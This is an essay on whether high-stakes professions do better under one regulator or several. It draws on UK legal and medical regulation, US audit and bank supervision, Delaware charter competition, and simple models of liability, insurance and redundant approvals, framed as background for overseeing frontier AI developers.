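# One regulator or several for high-stakes professions, and the lessons for frontier AI developers

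## What a professional regulator does, and what "one" or "several" can mean

A professional regulator has legal power to decide who may do a kind of skilled work, set the terms on which they do it, and act against people who do it badly. Countries organise these regulators in very different ways. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers every doctor who practises in the United Kingdom. Eight separate regulators oversee lawyers in England and Wales, and some firms can choose which one regulates them. An American accounting firm that audits listed companies has to satisfy both a national inspector and the accountancy boards of the states where it works.

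People have long disagreed about whether a high-stakes profession does better under one regulator or several. The question has recently become a practical one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals in 2026 would have those companies buy oversight from competing private verifiers, while others would put them under one industry-funded body or a public agency. The record of older professions can inform that choice, but only if "one" and "several" mean the same thing in each case, and in ordinary use they often don't.

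### Why governments regulate some work at all

Most work needs no special regulator, because customers can recognise a bad result, such as a bad haircut, and go elsewhere. *Understanding the economic rationale for legal services regulation* (Decker and Yarrow, 2010), a report by two economists, sorts services by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can assess a "search good" before they pay and an "experience good" as they use it, but they may never find out whether a "credence good" was decent work. Much legal work for ordinary clients is a credence good, since someone who loses a case can seldom tell whether the lawyer or the case was weak. A large company that hires lawyers every month can judge them much better, and Decker and Yarrow accept that the reasons for regulating may differ between kinds of client.

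Some clients who cannot judge quality pay for poor work and never know it. Others see the risk and stay away, so useful work never gets done. Decker and Yarrow think economists have underrated this loss of confidence. Markets usually rely on reputation to solve this problem, and Decker and Yarrow treat self-regulation as a collective form of reputation, in which practitioners police one another to protect a shared name. But reputation depends on customers eventually learning who did good work.

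A practitioner's work can also affect people who never chose the practitioner, such as investors who rely on an audit bought by the audited company. The Legal Services Board's *Understanding the economic rationale for legal services regulation* (2011), a collection of essays replying to Decker and Yarrow, includes a complaint on this point from the American legal scholar Laurel Terry. She thought the economists' wording sometimes suggested that regulation protects only the client, which would imply that a client able to look after itself needs no regulator. Her counterexample was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron was a highly sophisticated client of auditors and law firms, but its shareholders and staff bore the losses. The Professional Standards Authority's *Right-touch regulation 2025* (2025) gives a broader aim that covers such cases, "controlling risks of harm to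 the public".

Decker and Yarrow point out that school bus drivers are also responsible for people's lives, and that high stakes alone do not show which kind of oversight would work, or even that any is warranted.

### Admission, standards, inspection, discipline, redress

A professional regulator has five main jobs. One is deciding who may enter the profession. In the UK, the GMC checks doctors' qualifications before adding them to its register, and nobody may practise medicine without registration and a licence.

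A professional regulator also sets standards. Decker and Yarrow distinguish precise rules, which fix in advance what practitioners may do, from broad duties, which leave the regulator to judge conduct afterwards. Audit relies heavily on precise rules, such as the ban on auditors owning shares in companies they audit, while a lawyer's duty to act in the client's best interests is a broad one. They say precise rules suit conduct that would otherwise be common, or whose damage would be large and irreversible, and broad duties suit rarer harms and fast-changing practice. These criteria conflict for a profession whose possible harms are irreversible and whose methods change every year.

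American audit offers a clear example of inspection. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Each year its inspectors visit every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and they visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They select individual audits and go through the working papers. Inspection can find bad work before anyone complains, which matters a great deal when clients cannot recognise it themselves.

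Disciplining a practitioner is separate from providing redress to the person harmed. According to the Legal Services Consumer Panel's *A Regulatory Framework for the Future* (2026), the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can strike a solicitor off the roll and impose unlimited fines. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) brings most of the cases, but a senior judge, the Master of the Rolls, appoints the tribunal's members, so the SRA does not choose who decides its cases. A client who wants redress complains to the law firm and then, if that fails, to the Legal Ombudsman. If client money has gone missing, a compensation fund may pay, though the caps on payments and the discretion to refuse them vary with the lawyer's regulator.

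So even a solicitor, who has one regulator in the everyday sense, deals with three institutions: the SRA, the tribunal and the ombudsman. Arguments over one regulator or several are usually about *frontline regulators*, which directly admit, inspect and discipline practitioners or firms, even if a separate tribunal hears the most serious cases. A *professional body* is a membership organisation of practitioners that may represent them, regulate them, or both.

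### Four arrangements, and a layer that can sit on top

Under a *single regulator*, one body has authority over everyone who does the regulated work, as the GMC does for medicine in the UK.

With *assigned regulators*, the law gives each of several bodies its own group of practitioners, and practitioners cannot choose among them. British health care as a whole works this way. Dentists answer to the General Dental Council and nurses to the Nursing and Midwifery Council. The GMC is therefore a single regulator if "the regulated work" means medicine, but one of several assigned regulators if it means health care. Anyone who cites the GMC as evidence for either model has to say which meaning they are using.

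*Competing regulators* are regulators that a firm can choose and switch between. Some English legal businesses have this choice, which the Legal Services Board's undated project page, *The changing shape of legal services regulation*, calls "unusual in statutory regulation". A conveyancing firm, which handles the legal side of property sales, can choose the SRA or the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. *Regulatory competition* is the effect that regulators' efforts to attract or keep firms have on rules and enforcement. The conveyancers' council has advertised for firms to switch to it and stressed its "supportive" approach. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which speaks for clients and wants a single regulator, regards this as a step towards lower standards. The Legal Services Board found no clear evidence of substantial risk to consumers, but the regulators had recorded switching so inconsistently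 that this is only mild reassurance.

*Overlapping* regulators have authority over the same firm, which must satisfy all of them. An American auditor, for example, must keep both its state licence and its PCAOB registration to continue auditing listed companies.

Overlapping and competing regulators can look alike on an organisation chart, since in both cases several bodies cover the same type of firm. Their logic is close to opposite. Suppose several regulators differ only in how much they demand, with demands *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. A firm under overlapping regulators has to meet the highest of these, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). A firm that can choose, and that wants only the lightest rules, has to meet the lowest, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). Adding one lenient regulator changes nothing for the firm under overlap and may change everything for the firm with a choice. (Not every firm does want the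 lightest rules, of course, and real demands can conflict as well as differ in strength.)

An *oversight regulator* is a public body that supervises frontline regulators, not practitioners. It can sit above any of the four arrangements. The Legal Services Board oversees the eight legal regulators, and the Professional Standards Authority oversees the health regulators. The Authority's remit extends beyond compulsory registration, as its new standards apply to both statutory regulators and accredited registers, according to the Complementary and Natural Healthcare Council (CNHC, 2026).

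An oversight regulator like the Legal Services Board does not turn several frontline regulators into one, because it is removed from the work itself. In the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Board's chief executive, Richard Orpin, told members of Parliament that the Board cannot intervene in a frontline regulator's individual cases and has no power over law firms. The Board can set targets for a regulator, direct it, censure it, fine it and ultimately recommend that it lose its status.

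### How many, who controls them, who pays

The number of regulators and their independence are separate questions, though people often combine them. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, for instance, recommends replacing the eight regulators with "a single, independent regulator". A government could adopt either change without the other.

The Law Society used to represent and regulate solicitors. Regulation has since passed to the SRA, whose board includes both practitioners and lay members. Solicitors still have one regulator, but control of regulation has changed. Independence also takes different forms across the eight. According to the Legal Services Board's *Approved regulators* page, the regulators of licensed conveyancers and of notaries have no representative role, while the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales keeps both roles and leaves legal regulation to an independently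 chaired board inside the institute.

Control matters because of *capture*, which occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates at the public's expense. Capture does not require bad faith. Decker and Yarrow make this point with the envelope theorem, a mathematical result that an entrance exam can illustrate. Some level of difficulty gives clients and practitioners the greatest total benefit, and small changes from that level barely affect the total. Yet a slightly harder exam still keeps out rivals and raises fees, which shifts money from clients to practitioners. If the exam is harder than the best level by a small amount *d*, the total loss grows roughly with *d*² and the transfer with *d*. At *d* = 0.1, with both effects on the same scale, the total loss is about 0.01 and the transfer about 0.1. A professional body that leans only slightly towards its members can therefore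 cost clients a good deal without visibly reducing the total benefit.

The Legal Services Board found partial support in American studies in which professionals earned substantially more than other workers of similar skill. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the pay gap may also reflect abilities that the studies could not measure. Taking regulation away from the profession would not necessarily solve the problem. Decker and Yarrow also cite many economists who expect public agencies to come under the control of interest groups or to pursue larger budgets of their own. They list advantages of self-regulation too, chiefly that specialists can spot poor work more cheaply than outsiders can.

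A profession can fund its regulator without controlling it. The Legal Services Board is a public body whose costs fall on lawyers, a principle that the Legal Services Board (2017) traced to the Legal Services Act. It charges the frontline regulators a levy, and they collect the money from practitioners in fees. The Legal Services Board's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) puts the average at £27.88 per authorised person and presents the arrangement as helping the Board stay independent of the profession. The levy is compulsory, so lawyers cannot withhold the money if they dislike what the Board does.

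The table sets out five cases. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private body that regulates American stockbroking firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. FINMA is the Swiss financial supervisor.

| Body or system | Number | Who controls it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC, UK doctors | Single | Independent council of doctors and lay members | Doctors |
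| FINRA, US stockbroking firms | Single | Private body with industry and public board members, under the SEC | Member firms |
| PCAOB, auditors of US-listed companies | Overlapping with state boards | Board that the SEC appoints | Listed companies and brokers |
| Legal regulators, England and Wales | Eight, partly assigned and partly competing | Formally independent boards, most of them attached to professional bodies | Practitioners |
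| FINMA, Swiss banks | Single | Public authority | Supervised firms |

The number of regulators and who controls them vary widely here. FINRA is a single body funded by the industry, while England has several legal regulators that are formally independent. Funding, shown in the last column, varies much less, and none of the five depends on general taxation. Industry funding alone is therefore a weak objection to a regulator. The objection is stronger when the payer can withhold the money or take it elsewhere, as a firm can when its fees follow it to a competing regulator.

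### Two hard cases

English legal regulation has eight frontline bodies of very unequal size. An opinion piece, Legal Futures' *The case for a single legal services regulator*, gives the SRA just under 165,000 people, the Bar Standards Board just under 17,500, and the Costs Lawyer Standards Board 710. The Legal Services Board's levy figures imply a total of about 203,000 authorised people, so the SRA regulates roughly four in five. Economists calculate the "effective number" of suppliers in a lopsided market by squaring each supplier's share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the sum. The same calculation gives an effective number of about 1.5 regulators.

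Whether this counts as a plural system or a single regulator with some small neighbours depends on whether a firm can choose its regulator, and the answer varies with the kind of work. According to the Legal Services Board's list, all eight bodies authorise people to administer oaths, six cover probate (the legal handling of a dead person's estate), five cover the conduct of litigation, and only one covers notarial work. A notary therefore has a single regulator for that work, inside a system of eight. A conveyancing firm can choose the conveyancers' council over the SRA, but it can no longer rely on the council if it takes up litigation, which the council does not cover. Even a very small regulator can give firms an alternative, so a regulator's size is a poor guide to whether firms have a choice.

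Swiss banking is the opposite case. FINMA alone licenses the banks and takes enforcement action against them, but private audit firms carry out much of the routine inspection and report to it. Each bank ordinarily selects and pays its own audit firm. Of the five jobs, only inspection is open to competition, so Switzerland has a single bank regulator with competing inspectors. This raises the same risk as competing regulators, but only in inspection, because an audit firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. FINMA can counter this by sending its own staff to a bank, and it decides what to do about an inspector's findings. If FINMA assigned an audit firm to each bank and set the fee, it would still be delegating inspection to private firms, but banks could no longer shop around for one.

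## When competition between regulators should raise standards, and when it should lower them

A Swiss bank that chooses its own audit firm has a reason to pick a lenient one, but it may also have a reason to pick a demanding one if lenders charge less to banks that a demanding auditor has passed. Any firm that can choose its regulator has the same two incentives. Supporters of competing regulators expect them to cut waste and improve their rules to attract members, while opponents expect them to attract members by being lenient. Both outcomes are possible, and the disagreement is about the conditions under which each occurs.

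The fullest version of the argument concerns American companies, not doctors or lawyers.

### The dispute over company charters

An American company can incorporate in any state, whether or not it has an office there. That state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders, and the company pays the state a fee. Delaware has long been the favourite. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that a majority of the largest listed companies incorporate there, and that incorporation fees supplied an average of 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. A state does not inspect the companies it charters, so it is only partly like a professional regulator, but it does write rules for firms that have chosen to be governed by them.

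The legal scholar William Cary attacked this arrangement in 1974. He argued that because managers decide where a company incorporates, a state that wants the fees will write laws that managers like, and shareholders will lose protection against managers who abuse their position. He called this a "race for the bottom". The usual phrase today is *race to the bottom*, meaning regulatory competition that lowers standards below what the public would want.

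Ralph Winter answered him in 1977. Suppose a state's law lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there, so raising money will cost those companies more and they will fall behind rivals incorporated elsewhere. Eventually such a company fails, or an outsider buys it cheaply and replaces the managers. Managers who foresee this and want to keep their jobs will choose the state whose law makes their company's shares most valuable, and states that want fees will have to improve their law for shareholders. Ahdieh (2012) sums up Winter's conclusion as a "race to the top".

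Romano points out that Cary and Winter both assumed that companies can move between states at little cost and that states want their fees. They disagreed about whether managers' or shareholders' wishes decide the move. The paper *Self Regulation and the Professions* traces the race to the top to a belief that shareholders counteract managers' interest in lax rules. Without that belief, Winter's argument leads to Cary's conclusion that competition lowers standards.

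Hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes, cast doubt on the belief. Winter's argument relied on the threat of takeover to discipline managers, yet more than forty states have passed laws regulating takeovers, typically at the urging of a local company that was a target or expected to become one. Once a bid arrives, the managers may be about to lose their jobs anyway, so they no longer worry much about a lower share price next year.

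Romano, who favours state competition, regards these laws as an exception. Delaware adopted them late and in milder forms than other states. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually severe one, large investors pressed managers to opt out of it, and most listed companies there did. She also doubts that a national law would have been better, because members of Congress from a target company's home state often sponsored bills to restrict takeovers. Her last point is fair and applies well beyond takeovers, since the realistic alternative to flawed competition is a single regulator that has its own flaws.

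Share prices give Winter's argument some support. Across eight studies of companies that announced a move to another state of incorporation, prices rose by an average of 1.28% more than predicted. But share prices measure only what shareholders gain. Romano thinks that is the right measure because corporate law has no significant effects on anyone beyond managers and shareholders. Mistakes in audit, surgery or building safety do hurt outsiders, so even someone who accepts Winter's argument for company charters needs a further reason to apply it to those fields.

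It is also easy to misjudge whether competition is making rules better or worse. By Romano's account, Cheffins, Bank and Wells (2014) tried to show a race to the bottom since the nineteenth century by tracking an index of the strength of state company law. She objects that the index counts any law that gives managers more discretion as harmful to shareholders, so looser rules are worse by definition. Delaware similarly defends its law as leaving managers free to take business risks in good faith while punishing disloyalty, though it has an interest in saying so because part of its revenue comes from incorporation fees. Romano's objection also applies to professional rules, because dropping a rule does harm only if the rule was doing more good than harm.

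### From companies to professions

Anthony Ogus, a legal scholar at the University of Manchester, applied the idea to self-regulating professions in a 1995 article, *Rethinking Self-Regulation*. His 1997 encyclopedia entry, *Self-Regulation*, summarizes the argument.

Ogus starts from a complaint about professional bodies that hold a monopoly. Such a body can limit entry to keep fees up and ban advertising, which makes prices harder to compare. It can also forbid members to go into business with members of other professions, so that a client has to hire two firms where one would do. His survey of the research reports strong evidence of inflated earnings for lawyers, dentists, sellers of eyeglasses and dry cleaners, and less conclusive evidence for architects and several medical professions.

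Ogus proposes dealing with such abuses by ending the monopoly on regulation rather than taking regulation away from the profession. Two or more bodies within the profession would each set their own rules. If one body shut out competent newcomers, they could join another. If one insisted on an expensive rule that did clients no good, its members would lose business to cheaper rivals and eventually leave it. Each body would keep the specialist knowledge that makes self-regulation attractive, but would have much less power to exploit it. Ogus acknowledges that the bodies might form a cartel instead, though he thinks most industries are too varied for that.

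He also describes a variant in which would-be regulators compete for a monopoly. Each submits its proposed rules as part of a bid, and the government chooses the winner. Practitioners don't choose their regulator, so a bidder gains nothing by courting them. But someone in government has to judge the bids, which takes some of the expertise that the government hoped to avoid needing by delegating.

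Competing rules have another advantage, even if no firm switches regulators. When a profession complains that it can't afford a proposed rule, officials have trouble checking the claim. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) points out that most of the doubt should disappear if some companies already work under the rule. A single regulator that applies one rule to everybody can't make that comparison unless it runs a trial. The article accepts that maintaining several competing standards is wasteful.

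Ogus attaches two conditions to his proposal. Clients must be able to tell what each body's certificate means for quality, and their purchases must not do significant harm to other people. If clients can't tell what the certificates mean, he expects a race to the bottom, citing George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price for either. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality, and the price drops again.

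The same can happen to regulators' certificates. If clients cannot tell a strict body's members from a lax body's, they will pay both the same. The strict body's members then bear an extra cost for no return, so they leave. For Ogus's argument to hold, it is enough that the clients firms risk losing can tell the difference, even if other clients cannot.

His condition about harm to others is harder to meet in high-stakes work. Even a perfectly informed client may prefer the lax regulator when the harm will fall on someone else, as it fell on Enron's shareholders.

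### Four premises and the trouble with each

The arguments for and against competition between regulators share most of their premises. These are that firms can switch regulators, that firms weigh the burden of strict rules against the value of a strict regulator's reputation, that clients or insurers can tell one regulator from another, and that a regulator gains from having more members.

Many firms never switch, though. Bainbridge's *DExit Drivers*, a study of companies leaving Delaware, finds that very few leave compared with the number that newly incorporate there each year, and points to strong inertia behind a company's original choice of state. Most companies outside Delaware stay registered where they have their headquarters. Some scholars have concluded that other states hardly compete with Delaware. Romano replies that they compete defensively, by updating their laws to keep local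 companies, and that the mere possibility of a new rival can discipline a dominant state. Ogus is generally more doubtful that potential rivals impose discipline, because this requires a challenger that can enter and leave the market at no cost. A new professional body would have to pay for examiners, inspectors and a disciplinary panel before it had any members.

If firms rarely move, competition between regulators should have less effect, good or bad, than its supporters and opponents expect. A few large members may still have influence out of proportion to their number. Macey (2025), a corporate law professor at Yale, writes that significant stockholders increasingly express an interest in leaving Delaware. Macey (2026) argues that Delaware's legislature was undermining the state's main attraction, the perceived quality of its judges, by replacing judge-made law with statute. If the legislature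 did this to stop companies leaving, a few companies' threats to leave changed the law for every company incorporated there.

Particular people make a firm's decisions, and they may not bear the consequences. The premise about weighing costs overlooks this because it treats the firm as having a single set of interests. Macey compares Delaware to an outstanding product that fails because the people who decide whether to buy it place a low or even negative value on its supposedly superior features. A partner who retires from an audit firm in two years may care more about this year's profit than about the firm's name in ten. *DExit Drivers* finds almost all of companies' stated reasons for changing their state of incorporation implausible, and advises shareholders' lawyers to check whether the move gives directors and controlling owners extra protection from liability. Other firms, especially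 those with a long future and repeat clients, have good reason to choose a strict regulator.

Clients vary greatly in how well they can tell a strict regulator from a lax one. Legal work for ordinary people is often what Decker and Yarrow call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Somebody who buys a house twice in their life may not know that conveyancing firms can have different regulators, let alone which regulator is stricter. When clients don't distinguish between the regulators, the regulators share one reputation, and each can save money by relaxing its own rules while still benefiting from the others' strictness. Ogus notes that the members of a self-regulatory body also share a name, which gives the body a reason to suppress the same temptation among them. Splitting that body into competitors may just move the temptation from the practitioners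 to the regulators.

If a member's fee only just covers the cost of inspecting that member, the regulator is no better off for growing. It then has no financial reason to attract firms, whether through leniency or better rules.

Where the gain is large, people disagree about its effect on standards. Romano argues that Delaware's dependence on fees commits it to keeping its law up to date, because it would lose that income if companies left. If managers choose where to incorporate, as Cary holds, that dependence is alarming. Regulators also have motives besides fees. Ogus cites studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they thought the government might step in. Fear of intervention could make competing bodies all become stricter, whatever their members wanted.

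### How much of the harm does the firm bear?

For example, suppose a firm can choose between a strict regulator and a lax one. The strict rules cost it £30,000 a year more than the lax ones, but they cut the yearly chance of a £5 million loss from 3% to 1%. This reduces the expected harm by £100,000 a year (2% of £5 million), so the strict rules have a net benefit to society of £70,000 a year.

Suppose the firm bears only 20% of any loss, perhaps because it has £1 million in assets and would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It then gains £20,000 a year from strict regulation but pays £30,000 for it, so it chooses the lax regulator even though everyone involved is honest and well informed.

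More generally, let *c* be the extra yearly cost of strict rules, *H* the expected harm they avoid, *b* the share of that harm the firm bears, and *p* the extra amount clients will pay a strictly regulated firm. Society gains from strictness when *H* > *c*. (The client premium only moves money from clients to the firm, so it drops out.) The firm chooses strictness when

*bH* + *p* > *c*.

With *b* at 20% and no client premium, the firm rejects any package of strict rules that costs more than £20,000. It is right to reject rules that cost £150,000, because they avoid only £100,000 of harm. A single regulator might have imposed such rules anyway, and supporters of competition have these in mind when they argue that firms should be able to escape. But the firm also rejects rules that cost between £20,000 and £100,000, which are worth having, and opponents of competition worry about these. This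 range shrinks as *b* rises, and disappears when the firm bears the whole loss. In these terms, Winter believed that *b* is high for company managers, because share prices make them feel nearly all of the harm that bad law does to shareholders. Cary believed that managers feel little of it.

Several changes would lead the firm to choose differently.

| Situation | Firm's yearly gain from strictness | Extra cost of the strict body | Choice |
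|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears 20% of the harm | £20,000 | £30,000 | Lax |
| Liability raises its share to 40% | £40,000 | £30,000 | Strict |
| Insurance for the whole loss, priced by risk | £100,000 | £30,000 | Strict |
| Insurance for the whole loss, same price for all | £0 | £30,000 | Lax |
| Clients pay £15,000 more for a strictly regulated firm | £35,000 | £30,000 | Strict |
| The law imposes the strict rules on both bodies | No difference between the bodies | £0 | Either, with strict rules |

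Liability leads the firm to choose the stricter regulator once it bears more than 30% of the harm. But a court cannot collect money that a firm does not have. If this firm has £1 million in assets, it will bear only 20% of the £5 million harm, even if the law holds it responsible for the full amount. It would need more than £1.5 million in assets before liability changed its choice. Liability is therefore weakest where the possible harm is largest relative to the firm's assets.

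Compulsory insurance can correct this if it covers everyone's losses and is priced according to risk. Expected claims for the full £5 million are £150,000 a year under lax rules and £50,000 under strict ones, so an insurer that prices accurately gives the strictly regulated firm a £100,000 discount. A policy that covers only the firm's own £1 million gives it a £20,000 discount, so the firm stays with the lax body. Insurance that charges every firm the same price is worse than no insurance, because the firm no longer has a financial reason to avoid even its own 20% of the losses.

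Accurate pricing is also hard when losses are rare. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms under a lax regulator and 100 under a strict one, and large losses average three a year in the lax group and one in the strict group. If losses strike firms independently, the lax group will still have no more losses than the strict one in more than one year in five. The insurer would need many years to learn the difference from claims alone, and by then the rules might have changed. It could send its own people to examine each firm's procedures, but then it would be doing the regulator's inspection.

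If clients pay a premium of more than £10,000 a year for stricter regulation, that alone covers the gap between the firm's cost and its gain. The premium depends on clients noticing which body regulates the firm and caring about it. Where the harm falls on outsiders, the people with the most reason to pay for strictness may have no dealings with the firm.

A legal minimum works even if nobody notices which regulator is stricter. If the law requires both regulators to adopt the strict rules, a firm can't get weaker written rules by choosing the laxer regulator. It may still gain if that regulator enforces the rules half-heartedly, so somebody has to check enforcement too. Governments can impose such a minimum by licensing private regulators, which is part of proposals for AI regulatory markets.

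A lower minimum helps less than one might expect. Suppose the law requires only a basic set of rules that costs £10,000 and cuts the yearly risk from 3% to 2%. This is worth doing because it avoids £50,000 of expected harm. The full strict rules would cost the firm another £20,000 and avoid another £50,000 of harm, but the firm would bear only £10,000 of that harm, so it stays at the minimum. For firms in this position, the legal minimum becomes the usual standard, and competition does not raise them above it.

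### One approval or all of them

The lax body in that example is lax on purpose, but competing regulators can also let unsafe firms through when all of them are equally strict and doing their best, because they all make mistakes.

Suppose three regulators each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones. Their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance that another will make it. If any one approval is enough, an applicant refused by the first regulator can try the next. An unsafe applicant stays out only if all three refuse it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so 27.1% get through. With eight regulators, 57% would. If all three must approve, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of unsafe applicants get through.

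| Rule | Unsafe applicants approved | Safe applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The same three regulators therefore produce very different results depending on the rule for combining their decisions. Letting applicants choose their regulator does less damage if they get only one attempt, because the risk then stays at 10%. A shared record of refusals would help in the same way, as long as the next regulator took it seriously.

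Whether to require every regulator's approval depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are unsafe. One regulator would approve 10 unsafe applicants and refuse 90 safe ones. Requiring approval from all three regulators cuts the unsafe approvals to about 0.1 but raises the wrongful refusals to about 244. This is better than having a single regulator if one unsafe approval is more than about 16 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, which seems easy to accept for a surgeon and less so for a notary. The majority rule produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single regulator, but it requires regulators to vote as a panel, which competing or overlapping regulators don't usually do.

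In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued for redundancy in government, which means having more than one body do the same job so that one can catch what another misses. The fall from 10% to 0.1% shows how much redundancy can help, even though it looks wasteful on an organisation chart.

That gain depends entirely on the regulators making independent mistakes. If all three use the same test and misread it in the same cases, they approve the same 10% of unsafe applicants, and requiring all three approvals achieves nothing. Suppose instead that 5% of unsafe applicants have a flaw the common test cannot detect, and that each regulator's remaining errors are independent. Each regulator still approves 10% of unsafe applicants overall, but now 5% get past all three. That is fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly half of the gain is lost. Adding more regulators with the same test would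 never bring the rate below 5%. This can easily happen if regulators recruit from the same firms, rely on the same documents from the applicant, or copy one another's methods.

Sharing methods has the opposite effect when one approval is enough. An applicant that fails a test gains little by taking the same test again elsewhere, and in the example with the 5% blind spot, the share of unsafe applicants that get through falls from 27.1% to 19.2%. Making regulators use the same methods may therefore improve safety where firms can choose between regulators but reduce it where firms must satisfy them all.

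Each regulator may also do less when others are checking too, as Michael Ting argued in 2003 and Scott Sagan in 2004. A lone regulator's care affects the outcome every time an unsafe applicant turns up, but if the applicant needs approval from three regulators, each one's care affects the outcome only when the other two have missed the problem. With the same figures, that happens in one case in 100. Careful inspection still takes as much work, so a regulator short of staff may well decide to rely on the others.

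If three independent regulators slacken until each misses 30% of unsafe applicants, 2.7% get past all three, which is still much better than one careful regulator. At 50% each, 12.5% get through, which is worse. The break-even point is about 46%, so they have to become very careless before three do worse than one careful regulator. If the regulators share all their blind spots, any slackening leaves the public less safe than one careful regulator would. A supervisor can reduce the temptation to slacken by reviewing each regulator's decisions separately and counting each miss against the regulator that made it, even when another one caught the problem.

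## What happened where firms could choose their regulator or inspector

Firms that choose a lenient regulator may already have been riskier than other firms, so their later failures don't prove that the regulator was at fault. Researchers avoid this problem by studying cases in which something other than the firm's own condition determined who inspected it, or how many rival inspectors it could choose from. Several such cases come from American finance. Building inspection and hospital care are closer to the high-stakes professions, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret.

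### The same rules in different hands

A state-chartered bank in the United States has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. For many of these banks, the two take turns examining them on a schedule set by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. An earlier draft of the paper covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Because the comparison is between ratings of the same bank, the results can't be due to state examiners happening to get sounder banks.

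Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal examiners, as one would expect if those examiners made them admit that some borrowers would not repay.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed more often and repaid less of their government assistance where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This suggests that the federal ratings were more accurate as well as tougher. The evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank, though, because a recession in a state may both cause banks to fail and make supervisors reluctant to add to the trouble.

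The timetable determined which supervisor examined a bank, so the study does not test what happens when banks choose. It does offer evidence on why regulators are lenient. In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry. In the published version, they found no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, including the "revolving door" through which examiners leave for jobs at banks. They pointed instead to the different weight that state and federal supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. For example, a state supervisor might be lenient for fear that a harsh rating would cut off lending in a struggling town, rather than to keep the bank's fees.

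The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, created a similar test for investment advisers by moving those who managed between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared the change in client complaints against these advisers with the change for advisers who stayed with the SEC. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a fall in the stock market.

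The probability of a complaint against the advisers who moved rose by 30 to 40% of the average. If 10 advisers in 1,000 ordinarily drew a complaint, the move would have added three or four more. The estimate assumes that, without the move, complaints would have changed in the same way for the advisers who moved and those who didn't. That isn't certain, because the advisers who moved were smaller.

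More complaints could also mean that state regulators were better at detecting misconduct. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, pointed out that a change of regulator can alter the chance of detection as well as the amount of misconduct. But complaints rose more where state regulators had fewer resources, and advisers farther from their regulator responded more to the weaker oversight. Better detection should have produced the opposite pattern, so this explanation is less likely. The advisers who responded most also tended to have past complaints and conflicts of interest, and to face little competition.

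Advisers did not choose to move, so this study also measures a difference between regulators and does not directly test the effect of choice. Both results still matter, because firms can shop for leniency only if regulators differ in strictness. Bank examiners differed a great deal while applying identical rules, so firms that can choose their regulator may find a much more lenient one even under a common rulebook.

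### Banks that change their supervisor

A state bank cannot choose which examiner comes next, but it can change its supervisors by changing its charter or its Federal Reserve membership. According to Rosen (2005), a bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A state bank's main federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation if it does not. Of the 6,926 commercial banks in the United States in 2010, 5,544 held state charters, according to Rezende (2013), in *The Effects of Bank Regulator Switching on Supervisory Ratings*.

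A bank's managers can change its charter at any time. Whalen (2002), in a working paper for the OCC, noted that such changes appeared to have become more frequent over the previous decade but had been little studied. Some people thought the option made regulation more efficient, while others feared "competition in laxity", the banking version of the race to the bottom.

Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found support for the first view. Regulators seemed to specialise, so a bank changing its strategy could improve its performance by moving to a different regulator. Rosen also found evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted "a quiet life" and put in as little effort as possible. Such an examiner has a reason to obstruct even a sound new line of business, because understanding it takes work.

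Better performance is good for a bank's owners, but it is weaker evidence that the public benefits. A bank that takes more risk can earn more for years before it fails, and many of the losses then fall on others.

In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) later examined whether a bank could get a better rating simply by moving to another regulator. Comparing banks before and after a move would be misleading, since a bank may switch when it is already improving. Rezende therefore used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge. Lower fees give a bank a reason to move but do not make it any sounder, so if ratings improve after moves prompted by fees, the move itself is the likely cause.

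Banks received more favourable ratings after they switched regulators, and the effect was large for both national and state charters. This conclusion assumes that fees affected ratings only by leading banks to switch. That assumption would fail if an authority lowered its fees and relaxed its ratings at the same time, though that would also be a concern.

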